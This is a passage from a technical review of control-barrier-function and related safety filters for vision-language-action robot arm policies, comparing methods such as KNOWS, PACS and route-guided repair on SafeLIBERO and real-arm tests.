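$$d_i = \frac{\sum_t m_{i,t}}{\sum_t \alpha_{i,t}}.$$

Dividing by the area keeps a large box from scoring highest just because of its size. The object with the highest score becomes the target, and a control barrier function (CBF) keeps the gripper away from all the others. If the top two scores are too close, the filter treats every object as an obstacle, which is safe but prevents the robot from grasping anything.

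Reading the policy's attention takes only 0.8 milliseconds because the policy calculates it anyway. Tracking the objects and solving the quadratic program bring the total to 49 milliseconds, just within the 50 available at 20 decisions per second. The policy itself needs about 30 milliseconds more per step, so the system keeps up only if the policy runs in parallel with these calculations, which Park, Zhang and colleagues did using two graphics cards.

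They also added a third level to SafeLIBERO, in which the obstacle moves between two points for 1.5 s. The comparison filter received the obstacle's exact position from the simulator at the start of each episode and never updated it. The table gives safe success, averaged here over the four groups of tasks.

| Obstacle | No filter | Position fixed at the start | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the target | 11.5% | 63.1% | 59.9% |
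| On the route | 20.0% | 55.6% | 53.8% |
| Moving | 21.4% | 25.5% | 55.8% |

With still obstacles, KNOWS did almost as well as a filter with perfect initial information. With moving obstacles, it more than doubled safe success. Most of that gain probably comes from tracking the obstacles rather than from the attention head, since the comparison filter couldn't track anything. A fairer comparison would have been a filter that queried a vision-language model once and then tracked the objects.

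The same attention head may also help detect when a policy is likely to fail. In 80 episodes of the long tasks, all with the comparison filter running, the head's attention on the target early in the episode predicted success with an AUROC of 0.89. A robot could use such a signal to decide when to stop and ask for help. *Adaptive Safety Probing for Resource-Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* similarly proposes low-compute checks on the policy's internal values that trigger a more compute-intensive safety measure only when they find a problem.

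### Braking along the planned path

A robot can avoid distribution shift by staying on the path the policy has planned. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) introduces PACS, a filter that changes only how fast the robot moves along that path.

PACS turns the policy's sequence of actions into a list of joint positions, then calculates the fastest motion through all of them that stays within the arm's limits. It tests the next piece of this motion up to 1,000 times a second, in the same way as Thumm and Althoff's shield. If the test fails, the robot brakes along its path.

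The earlier shield accepts only one target position at a time, so a robot following a sequence of actions must either stop at every point or skip some.

Braking could itself create an unfamiliar situation if the policy had only received data from a moving arm. Römer and colleagues therefore give the policy images and joint angles but no speeds, so its input at a given position is the same whether the arm is moving slowly or quickly.

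In simulation, each method ran 100 times on each of three standard tasks while a ball moved across the table. A control barrier function (CBF) filter finished 4% of runs, while PACS finished 69% when the arm had to stop before any contact and 72% when gentle contact was allowed. The same set-up finished 70% with the safety check switched off, so braking had almost no effect on the completion rate. A version that handled the actions one at a time finished 41% to 44%.

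The hardware tests used a real arm beside a person, with 30 runs per row. The fork in the last row went into the mouth of a printed face.

| Task | Success, filter off | Safe success, PACS |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks beside a moving hand | 77% | 80% |
| Taking blocks from a hand | 100% | 97% |
| The same with a small VLA policy | 77% | 80% |
| Feeding with a fork | 63% | 63% |

Without the filter, no run counted as safe. Römer and colleagues count a violation whenever the arm could have hit the person too hard, given how fast people can move, so a run could count as unsafe even if the arm hit no one. In the sorting task they also tried a CBF filter, with which the policy finished 43% of runs. This filter pushed the arm away from the hand into positions from which the policy often failed to recover.

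Waiting works in these tests because the ball and the hands move out of the way. If a bottle stands in the path, PACS stops in front of it and stays there. Römer and colleagues leave stationary obstacles to future work, so their results don't show how PACS would perform on the original SafeLIBERO scenarios.

### Guiding the robot around the obstacle and back

To avoid a stationary obstacle, the robot has to leave its path, and the filter can help it return. In *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, Park, Hong and colleagues (2026) predict the gripper's path by adding up the movements in the policy's planned sequence. If the path enters the ellipsoid around an obstacle, their method draws one route to the left and one to the right. Each route has a point where the detour begins, one where it has passed the obstacle, and one where it rejoins the planned path.

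A score rewards distance from the obstacle and progress along the plan, and penalises long detours and large deviations. The better route then pulls on the correction:

$$\min_a\; \|a-a^{\text{task}}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|a - k\,(w-p)\|^2 \quad\text{subject to the CBF condition},$$

where $p$ is the gripper's position, $w$ the next point on the route, and $k$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of the pull. The second term applies only to the gripper's position, not its rotation. Since the CBF condition stays strict, a bad route can waste time but can't push the gripper into the obstacle, at least if the ellipsoid is right.

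On SafeLIBERO, with π0.5 as the policy, the results were:

| Measure | AEGIS | With route guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes without a collision | 64.7% | 69.1% |
| Task success | 62.8% | 65.0% |
| Safe success | 47.2% | 49.7% |
| Safe success, object tasks | 41.3% | 55.0% |
| Safe success, goal tasks | 73.8% | 67.5% |
| Safe success, long tasks | 21.3% | 22.5% |

The overall gain in safe success was eight episodes out of 320 (ten in each of 32 scenarios), which could be due to chance. The method has been tested only in simulation.

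The gain may be small partly because the prediction is short. Ten actions cover half a second, in which a gripper moving at 0.2 m/s travels 10 cm. The planned path may end before the far side of a large box, leaving little of it to rejoin after the detour. The detour can also take the robot through states unfamiliar to the policy.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) applies the correction earlier, while the policy is still generating the actions. π0.5 produces a sequence of actions by refining random noise in ten steps. After each step, the method predicts the gripper's path and makes the smallest change to the whole sequence that satisfies the CBF condition at every point. π0.5 then continues refining from the corrected sequence, so it can adapt the remaining actions to the detour.

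English and colleagues report that their method avoided collisions in 82.8% of SafeLIBERO episodes and completed the task in 81.6%, compared with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS. In the long tasks, their method succeeded in 76.8% of episodes and AEGIS in 43.8%. But the comparison is uneven. The AEGIS figures match those Hu and colleagues had published, for which AEGIS had to find the obstacles with cameras, whereas the new method received their positions from the simulator. The new method also seems to have had more time. In one scenario its episodes averaged 484 steps, while Hu and colleagues stopped episodes of that kind after 300. English and colleagues don't report how often their method completed the task without a collision.

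### Training on different routes

The remaining option is to widen the training data so that a corrected robot ends up somewhere familiar. For each task, Huang and colleagues recorded 50 ordinary demonstrations and then added 150 more of one of three kinds:

- **Ordinary:** the person takes the direct route again.
- **Varied:** the person finishes the task along curved routes or routes shifted to the left or right, with nothing in the way.
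- **Detours:** an obstacle blocks the direct route, and the person goes over it or past it on either side.

They trained π0.5 and GR00T N1.5 on each collection and ran them with a filter that follows the design of AEGIS. All tests used a real arm. No filtered run had a collision, so the task success and safe success rates are the same for these runs. Each figure in the table comes from 20 runs.

| Task and policy | Ordinary | Varied | Detours |
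|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge into basket, π0.5 | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge into basket, GR00T N1.5 | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Closing a drawer, π0.5 | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Closing a drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The gain for π0.5 is too large to be chance, and it comes from the variety of the demonstrations, since their number was the same. With 50 additional demonstrations instead of 150, the two new collections gave safe success rates of 50% and 60% in the sponge task. The varied routes are particularly practical because nobody has to guess in advance what the obstacle will be. Both new collections also beat ordinary demonstrations by at least 20 percentage points with obstacles of new sizes, of new types and in new places.

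Huang and colleagues support the idea with a short proof. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of states in the ordinary demonstrations, $p_\nu$ that in the added ones and $p_S$ that which the robot meets with its filter on. If the added demonstrations make up a share $\beta$ of the data, the total variation distance between the training data and the filtered robot's states satisfies

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_{\text{train}},p_S) \le (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{TV}(p_0,p_S)+\beta\,\mathrm{TV}(p_\nu,p_S).$$

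So added demonstrations bring the data closer to the states the robot will meet if they are closer to those states than the ordinary demonstrations are. Nobody can check this condition beforehand, because $p_S$ depends on the filter, the policy and the surroundings. The proof also concerns only which states the data cover, not whether the robot will succeed in them.

The filter was still necessary when π0.5 was trained on safe demonstrations. When Huang and colleagues switched the filter off in the sponge task, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% of runs after training on varied routes and in 65% after training on detours. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50% and 35%.

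The main drawback is the work of recording, since someone has to steer the arm through every extra demonstration. Some of that work may carry over between tasks. A policy trained on 100 detours from the sponge task and 100 ordinary demonstrations of the drawer task closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs, compared with 5% when all the demonstrations were ordinary. However, the method has been tested on only two short tasks, and not on long ones, where AEGIS performed worst.

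### Moving obstacles and the rest of the arm

AEGIS, KNOWS and the method of English and colleagues protect only the gripper, so the elbow can still knock something over. Several filters from autumn 2026 cover more of the robot. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) build a CBF for the whole arm from camera data and treat a held object as an extension of the arm. On SafeLIBERO, the filter raised the share of episodes without a collision from 23.1% for π0.5 alone to 91.2%, and also raised task success. They also ran it on a real arm among moving obstacles while people interfered. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) likewise protects several parts of the arm from moving obstacles.

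A robot that avoids obstacles better can still struggle to finish its task. Results in *Zero-Shot Reactive Obstacle Avoidance for Generative Robot Policies* (2026) suggest that frequent corrections can hold up a task even when the robot touches nothing. *WBAG* (2026) applies a stricter test on SafeLIBERO, in which the robot may not disturb any object that the task doesn't require it to touch. The best system in that comparison reached a safe success rate of 59.4%.

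### Dangers outside the geometry

These filters mostly reduce safety to a distance between shapes, which leaves out several kinds of harm.

SafeLIBERO counts a collision only if an object moves by 1 mm, so a gripper may press hard on a heavy pot without a collision being counted. PACS limits the energy with which the arm can hit a person. For a hand that could be trapped, the limit is 0.014 joules, about a twentieth of the limit for a hand that can move away. But PACS calculates this energy from the arm's motion instead of measuring force, and it doesn't limit how hard the arm keeps pushing after contact.

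When full movement is allowed, AEGIS may rotate the gripper to keep it away from an obstacle. If the gripper is holding a cup of water, no term in the quadratic program prevents AEGIS from tilting the cup and spilling the water. An engineer could add a penalty for tilting, as in Brunke and colleagues' semantic filter.

AEGIS checks only the distance between the gripper and one obstacle, so it can't predict when an object the robot pushes will hit something else. If the robot slides a bowl into a wine bottle, the bowl may knock the bottle over while the gripper stays well clear of it. SafeLIBERO would record this as a collision because the bottle moves. Wilkinson and colleagues treat a held object as part of the arm, which covers a bowl in the gripper but not one that the gripper pushes along the table. Predicting collisions caused by a pushed bowl requires a model of how objects move each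 other, such as the simulator in Bolla's filter.
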